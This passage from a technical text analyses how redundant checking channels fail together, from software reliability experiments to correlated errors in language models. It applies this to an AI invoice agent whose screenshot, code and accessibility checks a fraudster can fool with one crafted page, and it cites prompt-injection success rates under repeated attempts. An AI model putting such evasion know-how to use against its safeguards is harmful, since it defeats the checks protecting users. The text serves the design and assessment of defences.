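The simulation uses a distribution deliberately chosen to be the least favourable, so it is not evidence that fitted models usually fail on real channels. But an analyst cannot tell from single and pair failure rates alone whether the fitted model is wrong for their channels. In this simulation, an analyst who counted how often all three components fail would find a rate of about 26.5% instead of the model's 20.4%, and would no longer need the model to estimate it.

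### Multiplying by the chance that a channel has a flaw

The limits so far treat every channel as one that sometimes fails. Littlewood and Rushby's bound from the previous section instead multiplies the failure rate of a complex channel, A, by the probability that a simple channel, B, is imperfect. The bound holds however closely the two channels' failures are related, because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

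Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of B as a program drawn from all those its developers might have written. The product is an average over those programs. In the earlier example, A fails one time in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, so the bound on the average joint failure rate is one in 100,000. But an agent runs one particular B. There is a 99% chance that its joint failure rate with A is zero and a 1% chance that the rate is as high as one in a thousand, where it would stay until somebody found the flaw.

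The bound also holds when a fraudster can fool A at will, provided that a perfect B never fails on forged inputs either. P(A fails) is then 1, and the bound rises to 1%, the probability that B is imperfect.

### What B has to be like

A single dangerous failure during the final assessment shows that B is not perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel. A mathematical proof that B meets its specification is good evidence that B is perfect, but it is not enough by itself, because the specification may be wrong.

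They illustrate this with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of a fault.

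Other parts of the system can also make a good check useless. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want as little machinery as possible between the two channels and the safe outcome.

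A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, adds that the system needs a guaranteed safe state and a perfect way of telling whether A is healthy. An invoice agent has a safe state, since it can decline to pay. Under the agreement rule, it doesn't have to diagnose A, because a rejection from B stops the payment.

B might still be useful if it is only very nearly perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) consider such a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. A simple way to allow for B's rare failures is to add its tolerated failure rate to the bound. Suppose A fails once in a thousand cases, and there is a 99% chance that B fails no more than once in a million. The system's failure rate is then at most 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.000001, or about one in 90,000.

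### What the assessor has to believe

As the previous section noted, assessors' errors about A and B may be connected. Littlewood and Rushby argue that common causes, such as a requirement that both teams misunderstood, are the only sound reason for the two beliefs to be dependent. They put them all into a single probability, C, and assume that the system certainly fails if a common cause is present:

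P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The two probabilities in the product now apply only when there is no common cause. For the invoice agent, suppose B compares the payee's account number with a list the user keeps. If the user copied the number into that list from a forged invoice, B will confirm the fraudster's account even if it is programmed correctly, so C has to include this case.

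The bound is about one in 50,000 if C is one in 100,000, A's failure rate is one in a thousand and the chance that B is imperfect is 1%. If that chance is 0.1%, as in the textbook chapter, the bound becomes 1.1 in 100,000. Further work on either channel would barely lower it, since C alone accounts for one in 100,000. In British civil nuclear systems, one in 100,000 is also the recommended lower limit on the probability that assessors may claim for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby accept that their method may be inadequate for systems that must be much more reliable than this.

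In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) avoid estimating C by asking assessors only for their separate beliefs about each channel, but the result is far more cautious. If an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the chance of B being imperfect is below 1%, the bound on the system's failure probability is about 5%. This is because the two 5% doubts could both be true, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that A would then always fail and B would certainly be imperfect. The reasoning is the same as for the Fréchet–Hoeffding upper bound, applied to doubts instead of failures.

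The bound improves greatly if the assessor can say how bad things might get. Suppose the assessor is also certain that A fails no more than once in a thousand demands and that B's chance of imperfection is no more than 10%. The formula then gives about 5 in a million. (The paper prints 10 in a million because of a slip in one term.)

Assessors can also combine their confidence levels, which Littlewood and Rushby describe as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that A's failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below one in 100 million. The same beliefs are also compatible with a 5% probability of system failure, because the 85% statement puts no limit on how badly the system might do in the remaining 15%.

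Some assessors try to make up for dependence by multiplying deliberately pessimistic figures. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that, for this particular product, the figures are pessimistic enough if each exceeds the assessor's average estimate by at least one standard deviation, a measure of the assessor's uncertainty about that figure.

A DOM parser and a text reader need a different treatment, because neither is plausibly perfect. For pairs of fallible channels, Littlewood and Povyakalo propose asking assessors for the probability that the failures are "not worse than independence". Suppose each channel errs in 1% of cases. If the assessor's belief is right, the joint failure rate is at most 0.01%. If it is wrong, the only guarantee is the Fréchet–Hoeffding ceiling of 1%. An assessor who is 90% sure must therefore allow for an average of 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven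 times the product. Even one who is 99% sure must allow for twice the product, and that confidence could probably come only from records of how often the channels fail together.

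## How often channels fail together when nobody attacks

To measure how often channels fail together, a researcher has to run them on the same cases and know the right answer to each. This is easiest with software, so much of the evidence concerns programs and language models. Accident reports and maintenance logs add cases from real use, though they often don't record how many times the channels worked.

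### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The best-known experiment tested N-version programming, the use of separately written programs, which Eckhardt and Lee modelled. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at universities in Virginia and California to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

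Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

Their test of independence starts from the programs' separate failure rates. If the failures are independent, the probability P₀ that no program fails on a given input is the product of the 27 success rates. The probability that only program i fails is P₀ × pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), since one success in the product becomes a failure. Adding this up over all 27 programs gives P₁, the probability of exactly one failure, so

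P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the measured rates, this formula predicts that two or more programs would fail on fewer than 130 of the million inputs, but they did on 1,255. Knight and Leveson report a z-score of 100.51, which is the difference between the actual and predicted counts in standard deviations. A score above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

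A very large test can give a high z-score even when the departure from independence is small, so the counts are more useful to a designer. Two or more programs failed together about ten times as often as multiplication predicts. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, but independent programs with the same failure rates would do so on only about one input in two million. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

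Pairs of programs differed widely in how often they failed on the same inputs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed on all of those inputs. We would expect program 20 to fail on none of them, or perhaps one, given its overall failure rate. Adding program 20 as a check on program 8 would have given no protection. Program 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any program from Virginia.

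Some of the joint failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Four of them assumed that comparing two angles is equivalent to comparing their cosines, which isn't always true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

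Other joint failures had no such obvious explanation. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many came from mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. This fits the difficulty model described earlier, in which some inputs are hard for everyone. It also means a designer can't rule out joint failure by checking that two channels don't share a bug.

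Redundancy still reduced failures substantially. The average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. As Knight and Leveson quote them in the reply, they objected that the student programmers had followed no common development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a program with a six-page specification was too small to allow much diversity. They said their own, more disciplined experiment at UCLA had produced different results.

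Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The more disciplined experiment published no failure rates. It counted the faults that testers found in the programs, which can't show how often the programs fail on the same input. Its specification was longer, at 64 pages, because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which would have made the programs more alike.

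*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later experiment that used 20 programs from four universities and a method similar to the one at UCLA. Knight and Leveson say that the results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently, and that one of their own critics was on the team.

The critics may still be right that stricter methods would reduce joint failures. Knight and Leveson say that nobody had the data to settle this, and they claim only that independence failed for the problem they tested. Their result shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independence, but it doesn't justify applying their factor of ten to other systems.

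One of the critics, Mark Joseph, also objected to counting a joint failure when the programs gave different wrong outputs, since none of those outputs would win a majority vote. Knight and Leveson replied that the purpose of such a system is to keep working, so having no majority is a failure too. Joseph's objection is stronger for an invoice agent, which refuses to pay when its channels disagree. For that agent, the share of inputs on which all the channels fail is only an upper limit on the joint failure rate, because the channels may give different wrong outputs.

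### Giving the same wrong answer

Engineers long used N-version programming mostly in safety-critical systems, because writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. The protection this gives depends partly on whether different models make the same mistakes.

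Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the average was 42% across 349 models and 12,032 questions, and random choice would give 13%.

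These percentages are not joint failure rates, because they leave out how often both models err. For two models,

joint failure rate = P(both err) × P(same wrong answer | both err)

Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other, so that both err on 1%. At Helm's average rate of agreement when both models err, they give the same wrong answer to 0.6% of questions, compared with 0.33% if they picked their wrong answers at random. If the models also tend to err on the same questions, the rate is higher.

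Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two models with nothing in common might both choose the same one. That could explain part of the agreement, but shared errors would still be a problem for an invoice agent. The invoices with two totals, described earlier, could mislead both channels in the same way.

Kim and colleagues also looked at which kinds of models agree most on wrong answers. Being from the same company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where having the same architecture was associated with another 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the analysis controlled for these shared features. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew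 of no publicly stated connection between them.

Shared errors matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues had some of the models judge the others, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. When a judge and the model it was judging made the same mistake, the judge marked the answer correct.

Much simpler programs show a similar pattern. McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, used two of them to detect intrusions into computer networks. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other compared each new case with the most similar past cases. On 82,332 test records, 57.2% of the errors occurred when the two agreed, so an alarm that sounds only when they disagree would miss those errors. It would miss 90.6% of the dangerous ones, in which the system rated a threat too low, even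 after a conservative override.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report from the same study that the two programs erred together 3.53 times as often as multiplying their error rates would predict. The programs use very different reasoning methods, but they worked from the same records, so a misleading record could affect both.

When McDonnell and colleagues made the two programs stronger, the programs' errors became more correlated and the programs disagreed less often. A designer who upgrades the channels therefore can't assume that the old correlation still holds. Stronger programs may still fail together less often, because a lower error rate can outweigh a higher correlation.

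### Two copies of one language model

The researchers in these studies compared existing models or programs without altering them. To learn whether sharing a model causes joint failures, an experimenter has to change only the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this in 18,000 trials, which they call missions. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the results.

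Two agents worked in sequence on retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, not a language model, decided whether each agent had met its requirements. The first agent was always mistral-small-24b. The second was another copy of it in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor (ministral-8b) in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor (gemma-3-12b-it) in the rest.

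With two copies, the first agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Multiplying these rates gives a joint rate of 14.6%, but both failed on 36.3%, close to the Fréchet–Hoeffding ceiling of 37.2%, the highest joint rate possible given the two individual rates. Of the 2,418 missions on which at least one copy failed, both failed on 2,177 (90.0%).

Some of these joint failures may be errors that the first agent passed on, since the second worked from its output. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which the agents received each task separately and never saw each other's work. In one, two copies still failed together on 83% of the missions where either failed, so passing on errors can't be the whole explanation.

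Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the association in all three experiments. In one of them, two of the three agents were always copies of mistral-small-24b, and the association between those two stayed about the same whichever model the third agent used. This control makes it unlikely that the weakening came from something like a change in the mix of tasks between runs.

Using a different model from another vendor, rather than from the same vendor, gave no consistent further improvement, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses. This is only weak evidence against using several vendors, because the study tried just one model of each kind, and ministral-8b was also less capable than the model it replaced. Kim and colleagues compared thousands of model pairs and did find that models from the same company were more alike in their wrong answers, though the difference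 was small on Helm.

The failure rates in the main experiment were far too high for a safety check. A secondary run used a much more reliable first agent, grok-4.5, which failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, again mistral-small-24b, failed on all 33 and on 80 others. The joint failure rate was 1.7%, about 17 times the product of the separate rates. The second agent worked from the first one's output here too, so errors passed along may account for much of the excess.

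### Why the ranking depends on the statistic

Whether changing the vendor helped depends on the measure of association. The table gives the results of the main experiment, with 6,000 missions in each row. Overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one failed. φ is the correlation defined earlier.

| Second agent | Both failed | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | Neither failed | Overlap | φ | Odds ratio |
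|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.5% | 0.82 | 107 |

The pair from different vendors is more closely associated than the pair of different models from one vendor when measured by overlap and φ, but less closely associated when measured by the odds ratio. The difference in odds ratios is small enough to be due to chance.

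The reversal comes from ministral-8b's higher failure rate. It failed on 50.8% of missions, while the first agent failed on 39.3%. Even if ministral-8b had failed every time the first agent did, the overlap could not have exceeded 39.3/50.8, or about 77%. The measured 73.6% is close to that maximum. The two agents from different vendors failed at nearly equal rates, so their overlap could have been as high as 97%. Unequal failure rates also limit φ, to at most about 0.79 for the first pair and 0.98 for the second.

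The odds ratio avoids this problem by comparing the second agent's odds of failing when the first agent failed with its odds when the first agent succeeded. When the first agent had failed, ministral-8b failed on 2,289 missions and succeeded on 66, odds of about 35 to 1. When the first agent had succeeded, ministral-8b failed on 757 and succeeded on 2,888, odds of about 0.26 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives about 132. (The table has 131 because Bhardwaj and colleagues add a half to each count to avoid dividing by zero.) If a weaker model had three times the odds of failing in both situations, the ratio would stay the same.

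Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to rely on the odds ratio only after seeing the reversal. They report that the statistic they originally planned to use also shows a stronger association for two copies than for either mixed pair. They also point out that McDonnell and colleagues report φ as their main statistic, so comparing that paper's 0.61 with figures from other systems has the same weakness.

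The odds ratio alone isn't enough for choosing channels, because it measures how strongly their failures are associated, not how often they fail together. Replacing one of two copies of the same model with ministral-8b weakened the association but raised the joint failure rate from 36.3% to 38.2% of missions, because ministral-8b failed much more often than the model it replaced. The joint rate fell to 33.1% with the model from another vendor, which was about as reliable as the original.

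### Checks of the screen and of stored data

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the invoice example. It tests ways of deciding whether an agent that operates a computer has finished its task. In one method, a model that can read images judges what appeared on the screen. In another, a model writes a program that inspects the machine afterwards, for instance by looking in files and databases. The paper's own verifier, also called VeriCUA, can use both kinds of check and abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

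The table shows the per-channel error rate over failed runs, which is how often each method accepted a failed run as a success. It covers two sets of test tasks, one on Android phones and the other on desktop computers.

| Test tasks | Screen judge | Generated program | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |

Sun and colleagues' verifier accepted 7.7% of the failed AndroidWorld runs, about half the rate of either the screen judge or the generated program. The verifier chooses its own checks and combines the findings by its own rules, rather than applying the agreement rule to the other two methods, so 7.7% is not their joint failure rate. If those two erred independently, they would both accept about 2.6% of the failed runs. Given their separate rates, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 15.4%.

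The screen and database checks use different evidence, but their errors may not be independent, because the same language model, gemini-3-flash-preview, judged the screens, wrote the checking programs and carried out the tasks. If the model misunderstands a request, it may do the wrong thing, look for the wrong thing on the screen and write a program that tests for the wrong thing, so that both checks fail together.

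Even so, with the same number of passes, adding visual evidence brought the verifier's verdicts closer to the reference answers than rerunning the same configuration did, and it left fewer cases undecided.

VeriCUA rejected more successful runs than the generated program did on OSWorld, but slightly fewer on AndroidWorld. It confirmed 71.3% of successful runs on OSWorld, compared with 78.1% for the generated program, and 87.9% on AndroidWorld, compared with 84.8%. Sun and colleagues counted abstentions as rejections, and VeriCUA abstained on 22% of OSWorld runs and 18% of AndroidWorld runs.

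### Two accidents

Experimenters can count joint failures only under the conditions they test. Accidents sometimes reveal conditions the designers never considered, though one accident can't show how often those conditions arise.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up less than a minute after launch on 4 June 1996. It had two inertial reference units to measure its motion, one active and one on standby. Both had the same hardware and ran the same software, which engineers had carried over from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4. Part of that software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5's trajectory made the number too large to fit, and both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other.

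The spare unit could have protected the rocket from a random hardware fault, such as a broken component, but not from this error, because both units ran the same program on the same input. On that trajectory, the conditional error rate was effectively 100%, regardless of the units' failure rates in earlier use.

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 measured its airspeed with three separate probes, which ice crystals probably blocked briefly. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Three probes protect against a fault in one of them, but all three were exposed to the same ice.

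The two accidents correspond to different outcomes under an agreement rule. On Air France 447, the computers detected that the readings disagreed and handed control back to the pilots, which is closer to a refusal than to a false confirmation. Unlike the invoice agent, though, an aircraft can't stop when its readings disagree.

Earlier service experience also gave little support to independence. Knight and Leveson cite a crash in which a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system, and a report that about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe had shared faults. That figure doesn't measure how often those faults made the systems fail.

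### The beta factor

Engineers with maintenance records for many similar parts can estimate how often common causes make them fail together. The simplest widely used method is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failure probability p into two parts. A share β comes from common causes, which the model assumes disable every component at once, and the rest comes from independent faults. For two components,

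joint failure rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two pumps each fail to start once in a thousand attempts, and 10% of those failures have a common cause. The probability that both fail from the common cause is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The probability that both fail independently is 0.0009², which is less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 attempts, 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two pumps' failure rates. For failures this rare, β nearly equals the correlation φ.

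A third identical pump would reduce only the independent part, so the rate would stay at about one in 10,000. To lower it substantially, the engineers would have to make every pump more reliable or make the common causes rarer, perhaps by having different people maintain the pumps.

To estimate β, an engineer divides the number of component failures with a common cause by the total number of component failures. If a log lists 200 pump failures, and 20 of them occurred in ten events that disabled both pumps, β is 20/200, or 10%. With only ten events, chance alone makes any value from about 5% to 18% plausible. The engineer also has to decide which failures had a common cause. Two pumps that fail a week apart may both have had oil from a bad batch that the log may not mention.

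The assumption that a common cause disables every component fits Ariane's two identical units better than it fits separately written programs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 1,255 inputs made more than one of the 27 programs fail, but no input made more than eight fail. More detailed models have separate parameters for causes that disable two components, three components and so on, but estimating these parameters takes more data.

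An estimate of β also depends on the conditions in which the components operated. If the pumps in the log never faced a flood, their β can't include the effect of one. Likewise, failure rates measured without an attacker can't include the effect of an attack. Knight and Leveson generated their inputs at random, Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their tasks from fixed generators, and nobody deliberately iced the probes on Air France 447. Programs 8 and 20 failed together on 323 inputs in a million, but an attacker who knew one of those inputs could submit it every time, raising the pair's joint failure rate to 100%.

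## How one attacker makes separate channels fail together

An attacker can make programs 8 and 20 fail every time without making either program worse. An error rate is an average over cases, so the attacker can change it by choosing the mix of cases.

### Ten attacks on two channels

Suppose a tester knows ten ways to forge an invoice and tries each on two channels. The seventh attack fools both channels, and the other nine fool neither. Each channel has an error rate of 10% over the ten attacks, so the product bound on the joint failure rate is 1%.

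If fraudsters picked among the ten attacks at random, the joint failure rate would be 10%, because both channels fail on the same attack, the seventh. The tester could discover this rate by running the channels together. But a fraudster who has found the seventh attack will use only that one, and both channels will fail every time. The 10% rate is correct for the tester's mix of attacks, but it doesn't predict how often the channels will fail against this fraudster.

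In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) work through the same problem for two intrusion detectors, A and B, on a computer network. The detectors miss attack x with probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). If their errors are independent for any given attack, Littlewood and Miller's formula gives the rate at which both miss, with attacks in place of program inputs. The averages and the covariance in the formula depend on how often each attack occurs, and here attackers control that. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to report miss rates for each category of attack rather than one average over a mix of attacks.

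Some security engineers reject probabilities altogether for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a system's owner is still uncertain about what attackers will do, and that probability is the right way to express that uncertainty, even if it only measures strength of belief. They accept that past data are almost useless for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. They add that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it, so the attack rate before the discovery doesn't reliably predict the rate afterwards.

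### Multiplying worst-case rates

Suppose two language models check each invoice, one from the screenshot and the other from the page's code, and their answers vary from run to run. An attacker chooses the invoice but can't choose how this variation turns out. If the variation in one model is independent of the variation in the other, attack x fools both with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Neither factor can exceed that channel's worst-case rate, which is its error rate under the attack that works best against it. So for any attack, and any mixture of attacks,

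joint failure rate ≤ (largest θ_A) × (largest θ_B)

The inequality doesn't hold for average rates. In the example of the ten attacks, the product of the averages is 1%, but the attacker succeeds every time.

The product of worst-case rates can look far too cautious. Take these invented rates for the two models:

| Attack | Screenshot model fooled | Code model fooled | Both fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
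| Faint decimal point | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Old total left in the code | 1% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Two amounts labelled "Total" | 20% | 20% | 4% |

A fraudster limited to these three attacks should choose the last one, although it isn't the most effective against either model. It succeeds 4% of the time, while the product of the worst-case rates is 60% × 70%, or 42%. But the fraudster can also put a faint decimal point and an old total on the same page. If both tricks lead to the same wrong amount and don't interfere with each other, the combined attack succeeds 42% of the time, well above the product of the average rates, which is about 8%.

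The bound depends on the channels failing independently under each attack, so the description of an attack has to include any other condition that affects both channels. Heavy network traffic, for example, could make both intrusion detectors miss more intrusions. Littlewood and Strigini would treat the same intrusion under heavy and light traffic as two different attacks. If a designer still doubts that the channels are independent, the safe limit for each attack is the smaller of the two error rates. For the invoice with two totals, that limit is 20% instead of 4%.

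The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of several safeguards separately for each class of attack. Even where the product is wrong, the calculation is useful because it shows which attacks face only one safeguard and which face none. The book warns that the independence assumption fails in practice. In one of its examples, an attack passes from a quarantined language model to a privileged one through the channel between them, leaving a single layer of protection. The book's tests are meant to measure the correlations that the formula leaves out.

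A worst-case error rate is much harder to measure than an average one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers a gate calibrated on ordinary violations, before an adversary alters what it reads. The adversary has a budget, such as a maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text) it can insert into a tool's output. The paper writes η for the most that such changes can raise the probability of missing a violation. If η is 30 percentage points for each of two channels that ordinarily err 1% of the time, their error rates under attack could each reach 31%, raising the product from 0.01% to as much as 9.6%. Testing can show that η is at least a certain size, but only a mathematical proof can establish an upper limit for every change within the budget.

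### Checkers that always give the same answer

A DOM parser returns the same text every time it reads the same page. Its error rate on any one page is therefore either 0 or 1. Its worst-case rate is 1 if an attacker can build even one page that it misreads, and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying worst-case rates for several such checkers gives 0 if at least one of them is impossible to fool and 1 otherwise. A bound of 1 is valid but uninformative, since no probability can be higher. It is then more useful to ask whether a single page can fool all the checkers at once.

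Zhang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They aimed 17 types of attack at individual checkers, with 100 examples of each type. For every type, the checker accepted either all the examples or none. Eight types worked before the researchers repaired the checkers, and the four that still worked afterwards all targeted the accessibility checker. The average error rate of 24% after the repairs combines these four types, which always succeeded, with 13 that never did.

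The full gate stopped those four types because it also used other channels. When the researchers paired an attack that always fooled the accessibility checker with one that always fooled an unrepaired text reader, every forged page got through. This is consistent with the formula for worst-case rates, since both channels had an error rate of 1 and the product is also 1.

The tester's categories can hide the same problem. A text reader that misreads 20% of invoices with two totals may misread the same ones every time and always read the rest correctly. A fraudster with a copy of the reader can privately try invoices on it until it misreads one, then send only that one.

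Multiplying error rates can still work against a deliberate attacker if the defender supplies the randomness and keeps it secret. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) study a motor controller that receives encrypted sensor readings over three wires and follows the majority. To forge readings, an attacker records some messages and searches for the encryption keys. After trying a tenth of the possible keys, the attacker has a 10% chance of having found any particular key. If all three wires use the same key, the attacker therefore has a 10% chance of controlling all of them. If the designer drew three keys at random, the attacker has a 2.8% chance of having at least two, enough to control the majority, and a 0.1% chance of having all three.

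These figures hold because the attacker can't choose to try the right keys first. They no longer hold if a supplier leaks the keys or the encryption has a hidden flaw. Gashi and colleagues conclude that using different keys can make an attack much more laborious but won't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption.

### One author for the code, the pixels and the accessibility tree

The invoice agent's three channels read different formats, but whoever writes the web page shapes all of them, because the browser draws the pixels and builds the accessibility tree from the page's code. A fraudster can make all three channels confirm a total of $4,800 by writing that amount on an invoice for $480 worth of printing. Each channel then reads the page correctly, and all three report an amount the user doesn't owe.

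For this kind of fraud, the conditional error rate is 100%, however accurate the parser and the text reader are. Adding a fourth way of reading the page wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues instead rely on facts from outside the page: the user's instruction, the browser or operating system's record of where the page came from, and lists of approved sites. These can help confirm the payee. Checking the total requires a similar outside source, such as the printer's original quote, if the user has kept one.

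Most pages don't come from fraudsters, so a designer might hope that the problem is too rare to matter. Suppose that in 0.1% of cases one party controls what both of two channels see, and both always fail. In the other 99.9%, each channel errs 1% of the time, independently of the other. The joint failure rate is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. A tester who looked at each channel separately over all these cases would find an error rate of 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. Multiplying the two observed rates gives 0.012%, so the channels fail together about nine times as often as the product predicts. The tester would hardly notice the attacks in either channel's record, since they raise its error rate only from 1% to 1.1%.

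A third channel under the same party's control would lower the joint failure rate from 0.11% to 0.10%. Eliminating every channel's ordinary errors would also leave it at 0.10%.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves the general version for a set of detectors meant to catch catastrophic misuse of generative AI. Let γ be an upper limit on the probability of a common cause, and ε₁, ε₂ and so on be limits on the detectors' miss rates when it is absent. If the misses are mutually independent without the common cause, then

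joint failure rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

This has the same form as Littlewood and Rushby's allowance for common causes, so a designer can't use it to certify a joint failure rate below γ. To certify a rate δ, the product of the miss rates must be no more than (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). If the target is 0.05% and γ is 0.04%, the product can be at most about 0.01%, which two detectors with 1% miss rates just meet. If γ is 0.06%, no improvement to the detectors can meet the target.

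Eslamimehr takes this as an argument for diversity in vendors, training data and modality (the type of input, such as text or images). Diversity helps when detectors fail together because they share a flaw, but it doesn't protect the invoice agent from a deceptive page, because the pixels and the code are already different modalities and one attacker controls both.

Estimating γ is harder than estimating the β of the beta-factor model. Engineers can get β from maintenance records because pump failures don't depend on the estimate. For an invoice agent, γ depends on how many fraudsters think the agent is worth attacking. Eslamimehr recommends estimating γ partly from red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Such exercises can show that a joint attack works, but not how often real attackers will try it. If the share of cases in which one party controls both channels rose from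 0.1% to 1%, the joint failure rate would rise to about 1%, even if the channels themselves didn't change.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If two independent channels each have a 1% error rate and an attacker must fool both, the gate fails on average once in ten thousand attempts. It gives much less protection if the attacker can automate the attempts.

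| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Limiting attempts can therefore protect the agent as much as adding another channel. If the agent stops accepting invoices from a sender after 100 refusals, the sender's chance of success stays near 1%, unless the sender can open another account.

The formula doesn't describe repeated attempts against a checker that always gives the same answer to the same invoice. Such a checker will reject a failed invoice again, so the attacker has to try something different each time. In the example of the ten attacks, a fraudster who knows nothing about the channels is certain to succeed within ten attempts by trying each attack once, but the formula, with p at 10%, gives only 65%.

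The formula can also overestimate an attacker's chance of success. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a software vendor's article about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that an attacker succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts against an agent that works through a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached that level by about the eighth. Progress was probably slower because some test scenarios were much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of attempts for half of an agent's tasks and never succeed for the rest. The average is 10%, for which the formula predicts a 99.5% chance of success within 50 attempts, but the true figure can't exceed 50%.

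For the same reason, you can't tell from a success rate per attempt how many targets will eventually be broken. Anthropic tested browser agents against prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads, and allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. With safeguards, 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If the attacker used all 100 attempts everywhere, that average could mean that 1.4% of the environments were broken on every attempt, or that every environment was broken once or twice. Anthropic described a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

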